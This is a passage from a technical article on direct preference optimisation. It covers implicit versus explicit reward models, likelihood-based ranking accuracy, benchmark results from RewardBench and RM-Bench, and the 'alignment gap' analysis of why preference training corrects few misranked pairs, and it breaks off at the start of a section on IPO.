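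*RRHF* (2023) used average log-probability per token to test how well models ranked ordinary preference pairs from HH-RLHF. The base model LLaMA ranked 45.09% of the pairs correctly. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, got 45.13%, and Alpaca after reinforcement learning against a reward model got 46.03%. These scores are a few points lower than the averages in Chen and colleagues' survey, perhaps because the pairs or the prompt format differed, but in both papers the scores barely change from base model to preference-tuned model.

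The paper's method did change the ranking. It samples several responses, scores them with a reward model, and penalises the language model whenever a lower-scored response has the higher likelihood. After this training, Alpaca ranked 61.75% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68.49% for the reward model. A language model can therefore learn to rank responses by likelihood considerably better than the models in the survey do, if the loss compares the likelihoods directly.

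The same paper also reports that, under GPT-2 Medium, preferred replies had a perplexity of 21.46 and dispreferred replies 121.29. (Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so lower means more predictable.) If these figures are means over replies, the gap is compatible with the result in Chen and colleagues' survey, where the GPT-2 model ranks only about half of the HH-RLHF pairs correctly by the same per-token average. A few extreme values can dominate a mean. If 99% of the dispreferred replies had a perplexity of 21.5 and the remaining 1% had 10,000, the mean would be about 121. Ranking accuracy counts each pair once, so those few replies would hardly affect it.

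### Later measurements

Researchers have since obtained similar results for other DPO models. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests how well reward models handle subtle differences in content and style, includes four DPO models trained on different preference datasets, with Tulu 2 13B as the reference model. Their accuracies without the reference model were 54.4%, 53.6%, 44.6% and 47.8%. The preference data evidently made some difference, but none was far from 50%. Meng and colleagues also write that their observations agree with the finding that DPO models rank pairs at random by average log-likelihood.

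Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) made the most recent measurement in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. They had five instruction-tuned models of different ability answer prompts from UltraFeedback, and used a reward model to rank the five answers to each prompt. They kept only prompts where answers next to each other in the ranking had clearly different scores, which should remove many of the ambiguous pairs. They then ranked the same answers by average log-likelihood under several base models, before and after preference training.

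The base model Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked 51.6% of pairs correctly before training. It put the best answer first 23.85% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The paper's new training methods, which learn from whole rankings instead of pairs, raised its pairwise accuracy to between 53.96% and 56.70%. Ordinary DPO did about as well as the weakest of these methods. It raised the rank correlation between the model's order and the reward model's order from 0.03 to 0.10, which corresponds to ranking roughly 54% of pairs correctly. The standard error over five training runs was 0.0014, so the gain is unlikely to come from randomness in training. The survey's samples of 1,000 pairs could easily have missed a gain of this size.

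The rank correlation depended more on the starting model than on the training. Haldar and colleagues ran the same comparison on two other base models, whose rank correlations before training were −0.04 and 0.44. A correlation of 0.44 means roughly two thirds of the pairs were in the right order, well above any result in Chen and colleagues' survey outside the synthetic dataset. DPO raised that model's correlation by only 0.009. Some base models may assign higher likelihood to the answers of the strongest of the five writers, much as they do to the better responses in the synthetic dataset. The labels came from a reward model, so people's choices might not agree with the likelihoods as closely.

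These newer results still come from small models, and Qwen2.5 dates from 2024. There appears to be no comparable survey of the open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, which are often far larger and have been through more stages of training.

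## Scoring a response relative to a reference model

The DPO loss depends on how far training moves the likelihoods of the two responses in a pair, so a model can fit its preference labels well and still rank many pairs wrongly by likelihood. Researchers measure the fit with the implicit reward, which is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under the reference model.

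### Deriving the implicit reward

The goal of RLHF is to find the model π that, for each prompt x, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is β times the model's Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

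The solution has an exact formula. It multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

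To check that π* is the optimum, substitute this expression for r into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term does not depend on π. The expectation is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero if π = π* and positive for any other model, so no other model does better.

The table applies the formula to an invented prompt with only three possible responses.

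| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Optimal probability, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| β × log ratio, β = 1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Optimal probability, β = 4 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| β × log ratio, β = 4 | −0.78 | 0.22 | 1.22 |

For each β, the log ratios differ from the true rewards by a constant, β log Z(x), which is 1.03 in one case and 0.78 in the other. C always has the highest log ratio. But with β = 4, C is still the least probable response, even though the model is exactly at its optimum.

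For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the fact that a comparison does not need it. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels when one subtracts them. What remains of each reward is the implicit reward:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

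Putting the difference between two implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers y_w. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

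where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Developers usually train a separate reward model with the same loss, using the number that the reward model returns in place of the implicit reward.

Because Z(x) differs between prompts, implicit rewards are only comparable for responses to the same prompt. If an answer about bath toys has a reward of 0.5 and an answer about VPN services has a reward of 0.2, the first answer is not necessarily better.

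### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher reward. With implicit rewards, a pair counts as correct if training has raised the likelihood of y_w relative to that of y_l, regardless of their initial likelihoods. β multiplies both rewards, so it doesn't affect the accuracy of a trained model.

In the pair from the discussion of length, the reference model gives the preferred response a log-likelihood of −120 and the dispreferred one −100. Suppose DPO with β = 0.1 moves them to −118 and −104.

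| | Preferred | Dispreferred | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, reference model | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Log-likelihood after DPO | −118 | −104 | −14 |
| Change | +2 | −4 | +6 |
| Implicit reward | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the dispreferred response is still about 1.2 million times as probable as the preferred one. The loss on this pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44, and the Bradley-Terry formula now gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.65.

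The likelihood can also rank a pair correctly when the implicit reward does not. This happens if the preferred response's log-likelihood falls from −100 to −104 while the dispreferred one's rises from −120 to −118. Reward accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than ranking accuracy.

Before training, every implicit reward is exactly zero and every pair is a tie, so the convention for ties decides the whole score.

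Meng and colleagues counted how often the implicit reward and the average log-likelihood rank a pair differently after DPO training on UltraFeedback. Among the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-likelihood in almost half. The length penalty in the total log-likelihood cannot explain this, because they averaged over tokens. Unfamiliar data cannot explain it either, because the model had trained on these pairs.

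SimPO removes the disagreement between reward accuracy and length-normalised ranking accuracy. Its reward is the average log-likelihood multiplied by β, so the two accuracies are equal by definition. On held-out pairs, SimPO's reward also matched the labels more often than DPO's did.

Dividing by the reference likelihood partly corrects for length. As with subtracting the likelihood without the prompt, most of the effect of length cancels, but small changes per token still add up. In the worked pair, an average gain of 0.025 nats over 80 tokens produces the +2. R-DPO, a variant of DPO, adds a length-difference term to the loss. In four training set-ups that Meng and colleagues compared, its length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, ranged from 0.6 points below DPO's to 2.3 points above it.

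### Benchmark results with and without the reference model

*RewardBench* ranks DPO models alongside explicit reward models, which output a reward directly. It scores a DPO model's response by the ratio of the response's likelihood under that model to its likelihood under the reference model. A pair counts as correct if the better response scores higher. The main sections cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Another section reuses older preference data, including test pairs from HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences.

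Implicit rewards did well when one response was clearly better. Tulu 2 DPO 7B ranked 97.5% of the chat pairs correctly, and many of those pairs matched a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's. On the older preference data, it scored only 47.7%. The 13B and 70B versions scored 49.5% and 52.8% on that data, while the explicit reward models in the benchmark's top 20 scored between 71.4% and 75.3%. Measuring likelihood relative to a reference model therefore does not by itself produce agreement with the raters behind the older data.

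The comparison with explicit reward models is not entirely fair, because some of them had trained on other examples from these older datasets. The Starling reward models had not, and Starling-RM-34B still scored 71.4%.

Leaving out the reference model made DPO models clearly less accurate on *RewardBench*. *RM-Bench* gives a more controlled comparison because it includes DPO models and explicit reward models trained on the same four preference datasets. The table shows the average accuracy of both kinds of model.

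| Training data | DPO, without reference | DPO, with reference | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 62.1% | 60.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8% | 57.5% | 52.2% |

Dividing by the reference likelihood raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points. With the reference model, DPO also beat the explicit reward model by 2 to 5 points on all four datasets. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four categories of unequal size, so the standard error of each average is at most about 1.6 points. The smallest of these leads could be due to chance, though DPO led in all four comparisons.

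The benchmark's design probably explains much of the gain from the reference model. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. The benchmark compares every correct version with every incorrect one. When the styles differ, the correct response is longer about as often as it is shorter, so a total log-likelihood that mostly measures length will favor the correct response about half the time.

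The ratio reduces this problem but leaves a bias towards elaborate answers. Tulu 2 DPO 13B, scored with its reference model, chose the correct response in 86.9% of comparisons where that response had the more elaborate style. Its accuracy was 66.7% when the styles matched and 37.7% when the incorrect response was more elaborate. The best explicit reward models had a similar weakness. The Skywork model, which had the highest average on the benchmark, fell from 89.0% when the correct response was more elaborate to 46.6% when the incorrect one was.

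### Implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

An earlier study had favoured explicit reward models. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

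On the same dataset, the implicit and explicit models were about equally accurate, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

Lin and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. To vary the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To vary the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward model did worse in both tests.

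Razin and colleagues examine why this gap exists. They reject a suggestion in the literature that an implicit reward model has the harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They give a proof against it and an experiment in which implicit models recognised correct routes through graphs but could not produce any. Their own explanation starts from how the two models compute a reward.

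An explicit reward model takes the hidden representation of the whole prompt and response, h(x, y), and combines its numbers using a list of learned weights u:

$$r_{\text{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u,\, h(x,y) \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is large when the lists point in a similar direction.

Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the reward of some other response y'. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assumed that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. For the explicit model, the change is

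$$\Delta r_{\text{EX}}(x', y') = \eta\, g\, \langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) \rangle$$

where η is the size of the training step and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair badly. The new response gains reward if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response. Its exact words matter only through the representation. Since representations tend to reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a preferred response should gain reward too.

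For the implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the contexts before the two tokens by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. For a preferred training response, the coefficient is positive if the tokens are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place. For example, "yes" and "sure" compete for probability in the same position, so training that makes "yes" more probable can lower the reward of "sure".

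In an invented example, a model answers "yes" with probability 0.5, "no" with 0.2, "sure" with 0.2 and "never" with 0.1 before training. Training on a pair that prefers "yes" to "no" raises the logit of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. The new probabilities are about 0.784, 0.042, 0.115 and 0.058. "Sure" and "never" have lost the same proportion of their probability, so their implicit rewards are equal, and training has not taught the model which is better.

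Razin and colleagues prove this result for the case where every training response is a single token and both kinds of model can fit the training data. An implicit reward model then has an accuracy of exactly 50% on any pair of tokens unseen in training. An explicit reward model eventually ranks a pair correctly if the pair is ordered correctly along u, the direction in representation space that separates the preferred from the dispreferred training responses by the widest margin. It can still fail if the representations do not reflect the relevant difference in meaning.

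### The paraphrase experiment

In the most direct test of this prediction, Razin and colleagues used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four dispreferred ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts with these responses, starting from four small language models and repeating each run three times. They then tested the reward models on the original wording and on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

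| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrases | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit models handled new prompts well but not new wording. Their accuracy with new wording was about 2%, far below chance, so they almost always gave the higher score to the response that disagreed. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

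The reversal may have been so complete because both paraphrases of agreement began with "My response". In the training data, only disagreeing responses began with "My", so training would have lowered the probability of that opening. This fits the claim that implicit rewards depend on specific tokens, but paraphrases with different first words might have scored closer to 50%.

Tests on ordinary preference data gave smaller differences. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on 200 held-out pairs, and on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. They also used pairs from mathematics and programming, which are very different from the training data.

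| Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| *RewardBench*, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| *RewardBench*, programming | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about the same amount for explicit models (6.5 points) and implicit ones (6.7 points), so most of the gap on paraphrases already existed on the original test pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute the original gap to wording too, because the held-out responses resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. This explanation is plausible, but the controlled experiment supports it better than these results do.

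On new subjects, implicit reward models were at least as accurate as explicit ones. Their 22-point lead on mathematics is hard to interpret because *RewardBench* pairs a human's correct solution with a language model's faulty one, so a scorer could do well by telling the two writers apart. The programming pairs are better evidence, since the correct and faulty versions often differ by only one or two tokens. A score that adds up the probability of every token may suit such small differences, though Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this advantage to future work.

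They also repeated the experiment with models trained on RewardMATH, a set of mathematical preference pairs. Both kinds of model reached 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On the *RewardBench* mathematics pairs, which now differed from the training data in wording but not in subject, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. On programming, the implicit models again scored higher, at 74.0% to 60.4%.

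Dividing by the reference likelihood does not cause the gap. Razin and colleagues also tested a version of the implicit reward without the reference model, and it had the same strengths and weaknesses. The test in *RM-Bench* was different because its DPO models had trained with a reference model, so scoring them without it removed part of the quantity that training had optimised.

The type of change between training and test data may also explain why *RM-Bench* favoured implicit rewards. Three of its four training datasets consist largely of chat, while more than half of its test prompts concern mathematics or programming, where implicit models did well in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. But this doesn't explain the result in the study by Lin and colleagues, where the explicit model was better even though the move from Reddit posts to news articles was also a change of subject.

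The two studies' results also differ on held-out pairs from the training dataset. Lin and colleagues found no clear difference, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues made five passes over a small training set, until both kinds of model ranked more than 99% of it correctly. Lin and colleagues made only one or two passes. Longer training on fewer pairs may have made the implicit models rely more on particular words.

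### Choosing between the scores

Meng and colleagues object to the implicit reward mainly because a model generates text without the reference model. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 10^-40 to 10^-30 and that of another from 0.30 to 0.35. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 2.3 and 0.015, yet the model will write the second response about a third of the time and the first practically never. Likelihood is therefore the relevant score for predicting what a model will write, even when its reward accuracy is high.

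This does not mean that training should use the total likelihood directly. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with several losses and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two starting points, a model they had fine-tuned on public data and Mistral's released chat model.

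| Method | Score in the loss | Fine-tuned start | Chat model start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Total relative to the reference model | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | Average per token, with a margin | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without the margin | Average per token | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | Total, with a margin | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SLiC-HF | Total, with a margin and a fine-tuning term | 10.9% | 24.1% |
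| CPO | Total, with a fine-tuning term | 9.8% | 23.8% |

The methods based on total likelihood did worst, although total likelihood is the probability with which the model writes a response. They should have done best if DPO's only problem were that its reward differs from this probability. The average per token did better than the ratio to the reference model, but on the fine-tuned model most of SimPO's lead came from the margin. Meng and colleagues report that models trained with SimPO without length normalisation wrote long, repetitive text. This is probably because the loss pushed them to make long preferred responses more probable than short dispreferred ones. DPO avoids some of this pressure because the model only has to improve on the reference model's gap between the two responses.

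Reward accuracy on held-out pairs is the natural way to check whether DPO has learned from its labels, since it tests the same quantity that the loss trains. It requires the right reference model, because using the base model instead of the SFT model would mix the effects of supervised fine-tuning into the score. If a model went through DPO and then reinforcement learning, the ratio to the SFT model measures both stages together. Many developers do not release the reference model, and *RewardBench* and *RM-Bench* could include DPO models only when it was available. A base model has no implicit reward in this sense, because it has no earlier model to serve as the reference.

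The ratio is also more sensitive to rounding. In the worked pair, a change of 2 nats is the difference between two numbers near −120, and BF16 can represent numbers of that size only in steps of 0.5. Software that stores total log-likelihoods in BF16 could lose much of the implicit reward, even if it still put the two likelihoods in the right order.

Developers who need to score new responses usually have more reason to train an explicit reward model than to use a DPO model's implicit reward. Lin and colleagues compared the two in iterative DPO, in which a model writes new responses, a reward model chooses the better and worse ones, and DPO trains on the result. After ordinary DPO, Gemma 2B had a length-controlled win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86% when an explicit reward model chose the pairs and to 11.13% when the DPO model's own implicit reward did.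 Razin and colleagues found that explicit models also gave the two responses in a pair more widely separated rewards, relative to the overall spread. This is an advantage for reinforcement learning because earlier theoretical work links small differences in reward to slow learning.

An implicit reward needs no extra training once a DPO model exists, and it may be the better choice for programming tasks or other subjects very different from those in the preference data. Its accuracy on differently worded responses needs a separate check, which requires only a set of paraphrased pairs.

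## Why preference training corrects few wrong rankings

RLHF and DPO both keep the new model close to the reference model, so a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly can stay misranked even if training goes perfectly. Chen and colleagues derived the condition under which this happens.

### The ranking under perfect training

At the optimum, a response's likelihood is its reference likelihood times e^(r/β), divided by Z(x). Both responses in a pair have the same Z(x), so it cancels from their ratio:

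$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\; e^{(r_w - r_l)/\beta}$$

If a share α of raters prefers y_w, the Bradley-Terry formula gives α = 1/(1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)). Solving for the exponential gives e^(r_w − r_l) = α/(1 − α), so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

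Let c be the reference log-ratio, log π_ref(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x), which is positive when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - c$$

If 75% of raters prefer y_w, then log(α/(1 − α)) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. Perfect training shifts the log-ratio by this amount divided by β, which is 11.0 nats at β = 0.1 and 1.1 nats at β = 1. In the worked pair of 80- and 50-token responses, c is 20, so perfect training at β = 0.1 would raise the log-ratio from −20 to −9.0. The dispreferred response would still be about 8,200 times as probable as the preferred one.

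Perfect training corrects the ranking only if α is greater than σ(βc). For the worked pair, more than 88% of raters must favor the preferred response. For the bath toys, where c = 423.4, fewer than about 4 raters in 10^19 can disagree at β = 0.1, and more than 98.6% must agree at β = 0.01.

These results assume that the training data contain the true share of raters on each side. Most datasets have one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous and α/(1 − α) is infinite. No finite log-ratio then minimises the DPO loss. A model that could fit such labels perfectly would rank every training pair correctly, however large c was, but in practice developers stop training long before that point.

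### The alignment gap

Idealized ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the model would rank correctly at the optimum. Calculating it requires α for each pair, so Chen and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, which has four votes per pair. They did not know β for every model, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives measured accuracy and the lowest, median and highest idealized accuracy across those values.

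| Model | Average, measured | Average, idealized | Total, measured | Total, idealized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr DPO | 54% | 86 / 98 / 100% | 42% | 90 / 99 / 100% |
| Tulu 2 DPO | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 42% | 91 / 99 / 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 53% | 87 / 97 / 100% | 40% | 91 / 99 / 100% |
| Gemma IT | 54% | 73 / 73 / 97% | 40% | 67 / 93 / 100% |

The alignment gap is idealized accuracy minus measured accuracy. Using the median idealized accuracy, the gap ranges from 19 to 59 points across models. The 19-point gap is for Gemma, whose published figures contradict each other. Without Gemma, the range is 44 to 59 points.

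The size of the gap depends heavily on how we estimate agreement among all raters from a 4–0 vote. After ties are removed, every pair has a vote of either 3–1 or 4–0. A unanimous vote would again make α/(1 − α) infinite, so Chen and colleagues assumed that one rater in 1,000 would disagree. That is a strong assumption, because even if only 80% of all raters prefer a response, four random raters will all choose it 41% of the time. A more cautious estimate adds one imaginary vote to each side, which turns 4–0 into 5–1. The table shows how many nats perfect training would add to the log-ratio.

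| β | 3–1 vote | 4–0 vote, as published | 4–0 vote, cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 | 691 | 161 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 69.1 | 16.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The last row also gives reason to doubt the idealized figures for total log-likelihood. Idealized accuracy is lowest at β = 10, where perfect training can shift a log-ratio by no more than 0.69 nats. Zephyr's SFT model ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly by total log-likelihood. For perfect training to raise this to 90%, the model would have to be wrong by less than 0.69 nats on almost half of all pairs, but gaps between whole responses are usually much wider. The median figures, at β = 1, have the same problem. Per-token averages differ far less between responses, so their idealized figures are more plausible.

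A large gap probably remains for models trained with a small β. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the official Zephyr settings, with β = 0.01. At that value, even a 3–1 vote justifies a shift of 110 nats, which would reverse all but the largest differences in total log-likelihood. Yet Zephyr ranks only 42% of the pairs correctly by that measure.

### The loss a pair must reach

A second result from Chen and colleagues describes training before it reaches the optimum. Write m for the current log-ratio, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). The DPO loss on the pair is then −log σ(β(m + c)). The model ranks the pair correctly when m is at least zero, and the loss falls as m rises, so the ranking is correct exactly when

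$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

In the worked pair, DPO with β = 0.1 moved m from −20 to −14 and lowered the loss from 0.693 to 0.437. The threshold is −log σ(2) = 0.127, so the loss has fallen by more than a third while the ranking is still wrong. For large βc, the threshold shrinks roughly as e^(−βc):

| c, in nats | Threshold at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.474 |
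| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.0067 |
| 423.4 (bath toys) | 4 × 10^−19 |

If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, c is negative and the threshold is above 0.693. The loss on every pair starts at 0.693, so any decrease in the loss keeps the ranking correct.

The gradient shows why DPO has trouble reaching low thresholds. Each pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to σ(−β(m + c)), which equals 0.5 at the start of training for every c. DPO therefore gives no extra weight at the start to pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. It gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly, which are a different group. As the worked pair nears the point where its ranking would flip, its weight drops to 0.12. For a pair with c = 50, the weight at that point is 0.007. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this early loss of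 gradient "premature satisfaction".

### How many rankings DPO corrected

Chen and colleagues also counted the corrections in actual training runs. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and then trained each with DPO on the same dataset, using three random seeds per model. GPT-2 and Pythia made five passes over the data and Llama 2 made one. At intervals, they checked 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly.

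In one Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the correctly ordered pairs at that checkpoint were ones the reference model had already ranked correctly. The loss fell and the reward margin grew for most pairs, including those that stayed in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise.

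If the reference model ranked about 47% of the 1,000 pairs correctly, as the base Pythia-2.8B does on this training set, then 10% of its errors would be about 53 pairs. Correcting that many would raise accuracy by at most about 5 points, and by less if training also reversed some correct rankings. The model had trained on these pairs, so unfamiliar data cannot explain the result.

Chen and colleagues list the losses of individual pairs at the best Pythia checkpoint, averaged over the three seeds:

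| Pair | c, rounded | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| VPN services | 458 | 3.05 |
| Bath toys | 423 | 2.2 |
| Whether brainwashing is real | 419 | 0.95 |
| Skills of a receptionist | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Vacation in Austria | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Heavy objects in a piano | 0.3 | 0.86 |

An average loss above the initial 0.693 means that training moved the pair in the wrong direction in at least one run. This happened to all three pairs with a very large c. Updates from other pairs must have outweighed their own, possibly because the preferred replies are long and the other pairs taught the model something that made those replies less probable.

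A small c did not guarantee a correction either. The Austria and receptionist pairs flipped when β was 0.1 or 1, but the piano pair got worse. Its preferred reply begins "Just call it a dumpster fire piano", while the dispreferred reply warns that the user could get hurt. The label looks like a mistake, and a model trained on the rest of the dataset could be expected to rank the two replies the other way.

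Chen and colleagues observed that the hard pairs are much longer than the easy ones and that the easy ones have clearer labels. However, the score and the printed text probably do not match in one of their easy examples. The reported log-likelihood of the reply "What is a twice-baked potato?" is 675.9 nats below that of the preferred reply. A reply of about ten tokens would have to average −68 nats per token or lower, which is not plausible.

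### Whether low accuracy means that training failed

The optimum preserves part of the reference model's ranking by design, and correcting some pairs would increase the expected loss. If 75% of raters prefer the first response in the worked pair, a model that predicts this share exactly has an expected loss of 0.562 on a new rater's label. To flip the ranking at β = 0.1, the model has to predict that 88% of raters prefer it, which raises the expected loss to 0.627. Stopping training at the lowest validation loss should therefore leave this pair in the wrong order.

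Many pairs in HH-RLHF may be like this. The agreement rate between its crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers is consistent with a typical α of about 0.75. At β = 0.1, perfect training would then correct only the pairs with c below about 11 nats. The dataset has only one label per pair, so its idealized accuracy can't be calculated, but it could be far below the figures for AlpacaFarm.

This weakens Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the DPO objective is poorly suited to correcting rankings. They argue that the optimum has high ranking accuracy but trained models do not. However, they calculated the optimum on AlpacaFarm and counted the corrections on HH-RLHF. If β was large and the raters were divided, the optimum on HH-RLHF could correct almost as few rankings as the trained models did. A cleaner test would be to train a model on pairs with many ratings each, then calculate the optimum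 and count the corrections on those same pairs.

The alignment gap on AlpacaFarm mixes poor optimisation with poor generalisation. The formula describes perfect training on the votes of AlpacaFarm's raters. There is no sign that any of the four models trained on those votes, and the last training stage of Zephyr and Tulu 2 used GPT-4's judgements of other responses, so a model could fit its own training labels perfectly and still do badly on AlpacaFarm.

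The formula also assumes that training can change each response's likelihood without affecting the others, but in a real network all responses share the same weights. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses an invented model with three responses and one adjustable number, θ, to show what can go wrong. Raising θ makes the first response more probable and the second less probable. The published average rewards are consistent with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for the three responses, so the second response is best.

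The model started with equal probabilities for the three responses. Training with DPO on one set of comparisons changed them to 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, which made the best response the least likely and lowered the average reward from 1 to 0.895. When the dataset instead had ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the best response's probability to 0.48. So when a model cannot fit all preferences at once, the mix of comparisons in the dataset can determine which rankings it gets wrong.

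The Bradley-Terry assumption matters less, because the reference model's ranking can persist without it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives DPO's optimum without the assumption and finds that DPO still starts from the reference probabilities, then raises those of responses that are more common among the preferred examples than among the dispreferred ones.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects more broadly that, without additional assumptions, win rate is the only relevant way to evaluate preference training. Chen and colleagues' results would still stand, since they are best read as evidence that a falling DPO loss does not imply a corrected ranking. The threshold proves this regardless of the raters' judgments.

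### Fixed margins relative to the reference model

Researchers who want more corrections can change the loss. Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target for how far the log-ratio should move from its reference value. Its loss on a pair is

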